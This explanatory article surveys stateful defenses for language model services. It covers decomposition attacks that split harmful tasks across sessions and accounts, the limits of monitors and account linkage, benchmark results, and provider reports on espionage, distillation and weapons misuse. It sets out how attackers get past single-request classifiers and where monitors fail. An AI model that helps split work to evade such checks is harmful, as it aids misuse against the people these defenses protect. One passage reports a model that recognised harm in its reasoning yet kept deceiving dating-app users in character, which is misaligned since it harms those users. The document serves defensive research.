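# Stateful defenses for language model services: detecting misuse spread across sessions, and what it costs in privacy and money

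## Why single-request checks miss misuse split across sessions

Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, offer large language models as online services. A customer sends text, and the model runs on the company's computers and returns an answer. The companies forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. They enforce these rules partly by training the model to refuse and partly with monitors, which are automated systems that score requests or conversations for signs of misuse.

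A stateless defense judges only the current request or conversation. A stateful defense also uses stored information about earlier requests, from the same user or from other accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that most language model services rely on stateless defenses. These can miss split-up misuse, in which someone breaks a harmful task into requests that each look harmless (the research literature calls this a decomposition attack). Split-up misuse becomes distributed misuse when the requests are spread across several sessions or accounts.

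### The path of a request

Every request comes from an account, which may belong to one person with a chat subscription or to a company whose software calls the model through an application programming interface (API). A company's single account may serve thousands of end users who have no direct dealings with the model's provider. OpenAI therefore asks companies to attach a safety identifier to their requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, this label gives a stable way to trace activity back to one end user.

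The request also belongs to a session, which is one conversation or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools). The model works from the session's context, the text that arrives with the request. OpenAI tells developers that each text-generation request to its API is "independent and stateless". Anthropic's main interface works the same way, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, so the customer's software normally resends the whole conversation with every turn. Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the customer. Anthropic's stored conversations, a feature still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, and for longer if the customer attaches them to a lasting conversation object.

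A safety classifier, often a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden, also examines the request, and it can do so before the user sees any output. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a check that holds back the start of the answer until the request passes. If the request fails, the user sees no output. The service may then log the exchange, unless the customer has a contract for zero data retention, in which the service promises not to keep prompts and responses after processing.

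When a session ends, its context does not carry over into the next one, and under a stateless defense neither does the classifier's score. The provider may well keep the log, but the classifier doesn't use it. A company can have a month of someone's conversations stored while its classifier scores each new one as if that person were a new user.

### Splitting a task

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of the problem. Someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. Together the answers make up much of a design, even though the questions are not paraphrases of each other and none of them has to mention a robot. The person combines the answers somewhere the service cannot observe. A forbidden project can be split up in the same way.

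Sun and colleagues studied only tasks that met three conditions. The service must refuse the task when someone asks for it directly. The attacker's own weaker model must be unable to complete it alone. And the task must split into two or more requests, each of which a stateless classifier ought to allow. The last condition is the main reason single-request checks fail, because ordinary people also make requests that a classifier ought to allow. A hobbyist with a broken lawnmower, for example, also asks the battery question. This is a matched benign request, a legitimate request for the same help that the harmful task needs. If the two questions are identical, a classifier that reads only the question can't tell the two people apart, so the service must either refuse the hobbyist or help the attacker.

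Real fragments don't always look this harmless, and models sometimes refuse to answer them. Liao and colleagues had a model split 600 harmful goals into five neutral-looking questions each, then put the questions to eight models. About 90% of the answers contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 refused more often than most, at least in part, in 21% of its answers. But the great majority of those refusals were partial, and the researchers note that a partial refusal can still leak something useful.

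A monitor that reads a whole conversation does better than one that reads single requests, as long as all the parts of a task stay in that conversation. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor, with fixed instructions, on agents doing hard computer-security exercises as a stand-in for misuse. The monitor caught essentially every attempt, with modest false positive rates, when the parts of a task followed one another in a single context, but only about 20% when the parts ran in separate contexts. These were laboratory exercises, but providers have traced real campaigns that were split up in the same way.

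### What a stateful defense needs

A defense that works across sessions needs a record of earlier requests, a way to group them, a judge to assess each group, and a way to respond to misuse.

The record can hold the full text of past requests or something more compact, commonly an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and related texts get similar numbers. The provider also has to decide how long to keep the record and whether each account has its own or all accounts share one.

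Grouping requests is easy if each person has one account and keeps it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes for its defense that the provider can track a person's use across sessions under a stable identifier. Without one, the service must rely on similarities in content and timing and on account linkage, which is evidence that several sessions or accounts belong to one person or group. Liao and colleagues stress that the defense must find the related requests before anything can judge them. Even a perfect judge is of no use if the motor question never reaches it. Sun and colleagues describe two ways grouping can fail. It can split one attacker's requests across several histories, so that each history looks innocent, or it can merge requests from different people. In the second case, three hobbyists who separately ask about batteries,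 motors and sensors would look like one robot builder, and the service would block people who had done nothing wrong.

The judge is usually a language model, and running one over many old conversations for every new request would be slow and expensive. The 2026 system of Brown and colleagues therefore runs its judge only on selected requests. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier material. Once a cluster has enough moderately suspicious entries from different sessions, or a single request scores high enough by itself, a language model reads the most relevant entries together and decides whether to allow the new request.

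Responses range from refusing one request to closing an account. For high-confidence violations, OpenAI's guidance for GPT-5 describes blocking the user's safety identifier, so that all future GPT-5 requests with that identifier return an error. The guidance also tells developers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, and says that OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, which makes a mistaken block hard to undo. A slower option is human review. OpenAI's *Your data* reserves a right to retain and review flagged content in severe-risk cases, even for some customers who normally have zero data retention.

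Timing limits all of these, because a ban cannot take back an answer the service has already released. It can only withhold the parts the attacker has not yet asked for. Sun and colleagues add that a monitor that reads the model's answer must delay it or risk letting part of it out, whereas one that reads only the request can finish before the answer begins.

### Measuring a monitor

Four measures recur in the research. Recall is the share of real misuse campaigns that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests, conversations or users that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

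Precision depends heavily on how rare attackers are. Take an imaginary service with 1,000,000 users, 100 of them attackers, and a monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Both figures sound good. The monitor flags 80 attackers. It also flags 0.2% of the 999,900 legitimate users, which is about 2,000 people. Precision is then

80 / (80 + 2,000) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%: roughly 25 innocent people for every attacker.

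Perfect recall, catching all 100 attackers, would raise the monitor's precision only to about 5%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.02%, would raise it to about 29%. If there were 10 attackers rather than 100, the original monitor's precision would drop to 0.4%. The response to flagged users has to fit the precision. A team of reviewers might work through 2,080 flagged users, but banning them all automatically would be indefensible.

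Published rates also measure different things. In their 2026 experiments, Brown and colleagues treat a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, and compute the false positive rate over benign conversations. The rate per user would be higher, because someone who holds 500 conversations a year has 500 chances to trip the monitor. Sun and colleagues count single requests, and they report matched benign requests separately from unrelated background traffic, with ceilings of 1% and 0.5% on wrongful blocks. Separate reporting is useful because an overall rate can hide errors concentrated in the matched requests. Suppose that one legitimate request in fifty is a matched one. A monitor that blocked half of those and no other legitimate requests would have an overall false positive rate of only 1%, but it would make the service close to useless for the chemists or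 security engineers who send them.

AUC does not depend on where the provider sets the alarm threshold. Brown and colleagues used it in 2025 to test how well a classifier can spot harmful fragments one at a time. They took test questions that leading models answer and a second set, rewritten from the same source, that safety-trained models refuse. They split both sets into parts and used Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, to identify which parts came from the refused questions. Its AUC was 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from random guessing. On jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse, its AUC was 0.71. Training on examples of the exact attacks raised the figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The harmless and harmful fragments shared their subject matter, as matched benign requests and harmful ones do. This made the test hard,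 and a classifier would probably find harmful fragments more easily in everyday traffic.

AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it would be the same for 100 attackers as for 10. It also averages over thresholds that no provider could use because they would flag a large part of the customer base. Brown and colleagues therefore also plotted precision against recall at several ratios of harmful to benign prompts.

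### From image classifiers to language models

The idea of a stateful defense developed in research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small alterations that make a classifier mislabel it, and an attacker who cannot inspect the classifier can search for one by submitting thousands of near-identical versions and watching the labels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019, published at a workshop in 2020) proposed detecting this search instead of the finished image. Their system stored each user's recent queries as embeddings, to save storage and reduce the privacy risk, and measured the average distance from each new query to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. If the queries were too close together, the service could close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images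 would trigger it. Two standard attacks still succeeded, but they set off 288 and 6,377 detections on average, and the attacker would have lost an account with each detection. Some later designs pooled queries from all accounts, on the view that attackers can open new accounts cheaply. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) then tested four such defenses with attacks that adapted to the defense's reactions. The attacks' success rate rose to almost 100% against all four, including the best, which had previously held it close to 0%.

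Work on image attacks and defenses has continued. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on detection for a general class of stateful defenses and relates them to the false positive rate. Until then, designers had balanced detection against false positives mostly by hand. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a newer detector. In the paper's tests, the adaptive attack of 2023 evades this detector only by adding so much noise that the change to the image is no longer subtle.

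Chen and colleagues suggested extending the approach to other domains by building a suitable similarity measure for each, which is difficult for language models. An attacker who probes an image classifier sends near copies, so similarity alone is strong evidence of an attack, and the image defenses use the same step to group queries and detect misuse. The battery question and the motor question are not near copies. Liao and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings tend to retrieve texts with similar wording and miss those with a common purpose, so they trained their own to do better. Even a correct group of related questions proves little, since engineers also routinely ask related questions. The language model versions therefore use a separate judge to decide whether a group shows misuse, and Brown and colleagues began to benchmark such judges in 2025 on the histories of single users.

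Providers look for misuse across interactions in at least part of their work. OpenAI says, in a report quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, that it focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". But according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety systems compatible with zero data retention still evaluated each interaction individually in August 2026, although some serious risks may become visible only across several.

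## Misuse that providers traced across sessions and accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on some of the misuse they have investigated. These reports are the main public evidence that real offenders, not just researchers, spread harmful work across sessions and accounts. They usually describe the misuse in detail but rarely include how long it went on before anyone noticed.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

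In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. The group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs, handed them to separate instances of Claude and collected the results across sessions. Anthropic estimates that people did 10 to 20% of the work, mainly choosing targets and approving major steps.

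Within a single session, Claude appeared to be doing routine security work. The operators said they were testing defenses for legitimate security firms, and real firms send similar requests. Across sessions, the same operation was targeting many organisations at once and moving from inspecting their systems to stealing their data.

It is less clear how Anthropic noticed the misuse. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the company identified it by "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". In its report, Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature" of the attack eventually triggered detection, after the cover story had worked long enough to get the campaign started. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, at several per second. A simple usage counter might detect that activity without comparing the content of any two sessions. As far as the report shows, Anthropic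 did most of the work of linking evidence across sessions after detection. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities.

The report gives no start date, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaign ran before Anthropic detected it, but it mentions operations that resumed across several days. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began to prototype early detection of autonomous attacks, which suggests that it did not yet have a reliable way to do this.

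### Fraudulent job applications

The individual requests in a scheme can be even more ordinary than security testing. In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues summarise an OpenAI threat report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. These people might ask for a cover letter in one request and help with an interview question in another, as honest applicants also do. The researchers argue that OpenAI could see the fraud only by reasoning over the request sequences of many users. They do not report what first drew OpenAI's attention, how long the scheme had run or what the company did about it, so the case is better evidence that such misuse exists than that a particular defense works.

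Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also includes a case of this kind of fraud, an employment scheme from North Korea. If one group used both companies' models, each company would have records of only part of the group's activity.

### Networks of accounts that copied a model

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to do it with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

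This is a looser kind of distributed misuse than the espionage campaign, because the requests break the rules through their number and purpose and don't have to add up to a harmful project. Anthropic's example is a prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Across all the accounts, the total averages fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a developer with a coding agent could plausibly produce for honest reasons.

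Much of the evidence linking the accounts came from outside the text of the conversations. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and says some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies that had seen the same activity confirmed some of the findings.

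The February account omits how long the DeepSeek and Moonshot activity had run and what first exposed it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic responded by building classifiers for this kind of traffic, sharing technical indicators with other companies and tightening its checks on some types of account.

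Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies bought access through the same resellers. Linking two accounts may therefore identify the reseller but not the customer.

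These accusations come from a competitor. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek. This provides some corroboration, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. Anthropic also used the February account to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. There seems to be good evidence that the account networks existed, but outsiders have less evidence about who ran them and how much the operators' models gained.

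### Other cases from 2026

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One fits the definition of distributed misuse almost exactly. An Iranian spyware developer used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator, and divided the work into requests that each looked like harmless web development. Together the pieces formed tools for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards "performed less consistently" when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions, but does not give a refusal rate for them. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with outside partners.

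A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. Anthropic found the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By then the group had test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

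Sometimes a single session reveals the purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow used one account to request price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". The same account also produced briefings for the manager's director that openly described how to get around European trade controls. A monitor that read one briefing would have had strong evidence from that session alone, and the rest of the record showed what the mundane requests were for. Similarly, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce invented political news with a program named "fake_news_3.py". Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. It expected the person in Bangladesh to return and built detection for the habits it had observed.

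A network of fake dating apps left fewer such clues. Its operators used Claude to play thousands of invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with users in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the way it made money was visible within any single exchange. Even so, in a few of the exchanges investigators sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

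Two further cases show how an account's history can mislead an investigator. A French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the service. A history kept for each account would have mixed the activist's requests with those of the key's legitimate owner. In the other case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was writing software for military drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work and, read by themselves, would have given no reason for a ban.

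### What started the investigations

The September report describes nine operations that spread political propaganda or fabricated news, and how Anthropic found each one. Anthropic learned of two from outside tips, one from investigators who track the Russian Wagner group and the other from OpenAI, which had seen banned users return to its own service. It credits automated or other "internal detections" for two more and its own investigations for the remaining five. The report does not explain what led investigators to those five, so readers cannot tell how many began with a monitor that had linked several sessions.

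A block on a single request can also start an investigation. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. Anthropic investigated further because the research was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of their requests. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm. It banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's users could also still reach Claude through companies with zero data retention.

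A stateless classifier caught the first request, and investigators then used other records to find the network behind it. A provider can investigate this way only with the records it still has, which depend on how long it keeps conversations and whether the customer's contract lets it keep them at all.

### Investigating afterwards and blocking in time

In most of these cases, investigators reconstructed the misuse after the model had already given at least some of the answers. Brown and colleagues argue that a monitor for distributed attacks has to work in real time, because otherwise the attack succeeds. The espionage campaign partly supports their argument. Anthropic's report describes a competent investigation, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

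The real-time blocks in these reports were mostly based on a single request or session. For example, Claude refused openly malicious requests, and the biological classifier stopped the grant application. The clearest exception is a stateful defense against distillation that acts on live traffic. Anthropic says that when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks the request and bans the associated accounts. The company gives no figures for how many campaigns it stops this way, how early it stops them, or how many legitimate customers it blocks by mistake.

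An investigation that finds misuse after the model has answered can still prevent harm. Anthropic says it often sees propaganda campaigns while they are still being planned, whereas social media companies usually see them only once the posts are circulating. It also banned the builder of a commercial surveillance platform during the pilot stage, and found no evidence that the later stages had been used on real targets. A ban was much less effective against a consultant who had built a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. That system covers about 25 million phone SIM cards and runs on local computers with a local language model, so closing the account stopped further design work but did not shut the system down.

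Investigations can also improve later blocking. Anthropic says it used what it learned in many of the cases to build new detections. These should help against an offender who comes back with the same habits, but the reports give no results on how often this works.

### What the reports cannot count

Calculating recall requires knowing how many campaigns took place, including those nobody noticed. Suppose a provider traces 30 distributed campaigns in a year. Its recall is 75% if there were 40 and 3% if there were 1,000, but its published report could look the same in both cases. The two propaganda operations found through outside tips suggest that Anthropic's own systems missed some, or at least had not yet acted on them. We can't tell from these two cases how many others both Anthropic and the outsiders missed.

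Misuse also comes to light through the harm it causes. Brown and colleagues cite a man who set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT questions that looked harmless one at a time, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. One person died and seven were injured. No safeguard prevented the explosion, and nobody knows how many people with similar plans asked similar questions and then did nothing.

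The campaigns that providers catch are probably not representative, because an operation that sends several requests a second or describes its own output as fake news is easier to find than one that does neither. Anthropic similarly says that in biology, openly malicious intent often marks an unsophisticated user. A monitor tuned to the published cases might therefore do well against conspicuous offenders but poorly against careful ones, who may worry the provider more.

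Providers choose which cases to publish, so a count of published cases is a poor guide to trends. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. The jump from 16 million exchanges in February to 151 million in the summer could mean that copying increased, that Anthropic got better at attributing it, or both.

The provider also writes the report of the misuse itself, usually from records that no outsider can inspect. Independent evidence supports a few cases. The investigators of the Wagner group confirmed the identities of people in one propaganda network, and the surveillance platform closely matched a product that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Most of the other attributions rest largely on the provider's word.

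The reports also omit how many customers the companies flagged, investigated and then cleared, and how many they banned by mistake. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate precision or a false positive rate. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of attacks in a stream of harmless requests.

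## Experiments with monitors that read one user's history

In 2025 Brown and colleagues tested monitoring on the simulated histories of single users. Their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses is a procedure for producing harmful exam questions. They used the questions to measure how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task, and then how well a monitor can tell attackers from other users. Later experiments tested monitors that follow one long conversation. In all of these experiments the monitor receives a history that is already grouped correctly, so they test how well it judges a history but not how well the grouping can be done.

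### Questions an attacker would need help with

An attacker has little reason to use a monitored service for a task that a free model can do at home. Many older safety tests don't account for this. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks of HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests, most of the models Brown and colleagues tested, including weak ones, scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. On WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions without refusing. An attacker doesn't need to split up a question that the model will answer directly, so WMDP can't show whether a monitor would catch an attacker who did.

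The researchers therefore wanted questions that weak models get wrong, that strong models with safety training refuse, and that a strong model without such training could answer. These conditions let them measure misuse uplift, which they define as

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone.

If a weak model answers 25% of the questions correctly alone and 50% with help, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If it answers 90% correctly alone, the uplift can't exceed 10 points, however much the strong model helps.

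The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics, then applied three filters. The first kept questions on which three strong and compliant models agreed about the answer, which the researchers treated as a proxy for correctness. The second kept those that Claude refused. The third kept those that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four runs out of five. Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter, 1,227 passed the second, and 50 biology questions remained at the end. The paper's appendix instead describes three rounds of generation totaling 7,500 candidates. On either count, about 1% or fewer survived. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

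The biology questions seem to test biology. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean an identical ranking) with performance on hard biology benchmarks. The correlation for WMDP's own biology questions was 0.11.

GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the 50 questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When Qwen2.5-7B split the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the success rate rose to 45.3%, and to 50.6% with an improved version of the attack. Qwen2.5-7B alone does about as well as guessing (25% on four-option questions), so the uplift was roughly 25 points. No jailbreak exceeded 18.7% on GPT-5. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, the best jailbreak reached 88.7% and splitting reached 82.0%. Splitting therefore had its biggest advantage over jailbreaks on the model that refused direct requests most often.

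The uplift depends just as much on the weak model. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, so even a perfect monitor at OpenAI would not have hindered an attacker using that model on these questions. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points from GPT-5's help, but partly because it refused many of the direct questions, so the gain overstates how much knowledge it lacked. The uplift was generally smaller for the cybersecurity questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

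### A window and a buffer

The simpler of the two monitors that Brown and colleagues tested is a rolling window. It collects the user's latest requests from all sessions, as many as the judge can read at once, and the judge decides from them whether the user is harmful. Once the window is full, each new request replaces the oldest. The paper gives the limit as below 100 requests in one place and 30 in another, assuming that a request takes about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and that the judge can read about 32,000.

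The second monitor is a buffer, which selects requests by suspicion instead of by date:

1. A version of Llama-Guard-3-8B that the researchers had trained on examples of the attack scores every request by itself.
2. The buffer keeps the 30 requests with the highest scores in the user's history, however old they are. A user with fewer than 30 requests has all of them in the buffer.
3. When a new request arrives, a judge reads the buffer's contents, ordered from most to least suspicious, and looks for a pattern of misuse. The judge is either the same Llama Guard or Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model.
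4. If the judge labels the user harmful, the service refuses that user's later requests.

Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, and 20 harmful ones are spread evenly among them. A window of 100 requests holds about 5 of the harmful ones, and a window of 30 holds one or two. The buffer can hold all 20 if they score higher than nearly all of the 380 harmless requests.

The 20 harmful requests probably won't all be among the 30 highest-scoring. The trained Llama Guard had an AUC of 0.76 on single fragments. If the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, the average harmful request scores one standard deviation above the average harmless one. The 30 highest-scoring requests would then include about 6 of the 20 harmful ones and 24 harmless ones, which is still four times as many harmful requests as a window of the same size would hold. But a user who had sent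 400 harmless requests would also have a buffer filled with their 30 highest-scoring ones, and the judge has to tell the two buffers apart.

To test this, the researchers simulated benign and harmful users with histories of 10 to 400 requests. The buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B was. The two Llama Guard scores aren't strictly comparable, because 0.76 is for ranking single requests and 0.79 is for ranking users. Still, the larger model gained far more from seeing requests together, which makes sense if finding a common purpose takes more reasoning than spotting a dangerous phrase.

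### When harmful requests are rare

The window worked well when half of a user's requests were harmful and failed when only a small share were. A monitor that judges requests one at a time also loses precision as harmful requests become rarer. Brown and colleagues report precision at a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful cases:

| Harmful share of requests | Precision, single requests | Precision, buffer |
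|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | below 0.1% | 17.4% |

The researchers conclude that the buffer "dramatically outperforms" the single-request monitor because its precision holds up as harmful requests become rarer. But the buffer still raises four to seven false flags for every correct one, which is far too many for automatic bans.

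The buffer's precision may also be less robust than it looks in the table. When 1 in 4,000 of a user's requests is harmful, a history of 400 requests usually contains no harmful ones. Unless the histories used for this table were much longer than those in the rest of the experiment, the judge had nothing to find in most of those cases. The buffer's precision also barely changes when the threshold is set to catch 99% of harmful users. A monitor that flagged almost everybody would show the same pattern, since its precision would roughly equal the share of harmful users in the test. The table's "false positive rate" column doesn't settle how many benign users the monitor flagged, because its values are just one minus the precision.

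The AUC results are better evidence that the buffer helps, but they don't show that a provider could run it at an acceptable false positive rate. Brown and colleagues conclude that split-up attacks can still often get past such detectors.

### Sequential monitors within one conversation

In 2025 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, a language model that rereads a conversation each time a message arrives and judges all the requests so far together. They built a dataset for it, DecomposedHarm, in which people checked that harmful tasks had been split into harmless-looking steps. Its agent portion has 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences. The harmful ones run from three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. The original test gives a monitor credit for any flag up to that point, including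 one on the first request.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) retested this design with newer models in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's side, so they had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the agent's replies and simulate its tool results. Each completed run is a single conversation, which the monitor reads as it grows, message by message.

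The researchers also measured whether the monitor's first flag came at a useful time. For each harmful run, they defined a harm window that starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. In one example, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen passwords to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before there were grounds to stop it, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft. The median window for split-up tasks was 10 messages long.

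With Gemma 4 as the monitor, and with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of harmless runs, four of the designs gave these results:

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks (the sequential monitor) | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
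| Quotations that a first model selects from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to 4%. But the monitor that read one message at a time still had an AUC of 0.90, much higher than the 0.60 to 0.76 that Brown and colleagues found for single fragments, probably because these monitors read what the agent does. An agent that sends a phishing email is doing something visibly wrong in that message, even if the user's instructions looked innocent. The fragments in the 2025 benchmark were questions of fact, which give a monitor much less evidence of misuse. Any monitor will score better on a benchmark whose individual parts look harmful, so how much a stateful defense adds depends heavily on how harmless the parts look.

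The low figures in the last column come almost entirely from flags that were too early. Pramod and colleagues found that these flags often fell on preparatory steps that caused no harm by themselves. In one of the 21 early flags they inspected, nothing harmful had yet appeared. The sequential monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to it, and after allowing for this, it did about as well as the version that judges actions. A provider might be happy to catch an attacker a few messages early, but a human reviewer who receives the flag may find little in the conversation to justify it and close the case.

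The researchers also tested the monitors on copies of the harmful runs, changed so that the agent refuses to continue. When it refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28 to 48% of the copies on most models. The researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm occurred. I am less sure that they should count as false positives for a monitor meant to assess users, since a user who is refused has still asked for something harmful. Anthropic, for example, found the platform for life-science researchers by following up a blocked request.

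A false positive rate of 10% is high. On the imaginary service from the first section, with 1,000,000 users including 100 attackers, the sequential monitor would catch about 96 attackers and flag about 100,000 innocent people, even if it judged each user only once. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* uses the 10% rate to compare monitors, and warns in its ethics statement against treating the AUCs as proof that these monitors are ready for real traffic.

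Pramod and colleagues tested more monitor models than the 2025 work did. They ran all the prompted designs on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and repeated the main ones on eight other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. This guards against the possibility that the results only reflect Gemma recognising its own writing, but they still depend on Gemma because it wrote every agent reply and tool result. Language models also marked where each harm window begins. When two different models marked the same 40 runs, they chose the same message in only 67.5% of them, so the timing results are less reliable than the recall figures.

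The sequential monitor also did poorly on the benchmark's prompt injection cases, in which an email or web page that the agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. The user is innocent in these cases, and the monitor's AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Telling the monitor to judge the agent's actions raised this to 0.985 and lowered the AUC on split-up tasks by less than 0.01.

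### Stopping the answer that completes the task

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that checks each answer before the service releases it. Its objective is to stop the first answer that, together with the conversation so far, would be enough to enable a harmful act.

Suppose building the robot from the first section were forbidden, and someone asked about its battery, then its motor, then its sensors in one conversation. TurnGate would let the battery and motor answers through and withhold the sensor answer if that answer completed the design. An engineer who wanted only the first two answers would get them without noticing the monitor. A monitor that flagged the conversation at the battery question would have blocked both.

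Detecting the exact point at which a conversation has given the user enough information for a harmful task requires knowing what the task involves and what the user can already do. An attacker who understands motors needs only the other two answers, but the conversation doesn't show what the attacker understands. A monitor that acts only when the user asks for the last piece also has no margin for error, because the user already has everything else.

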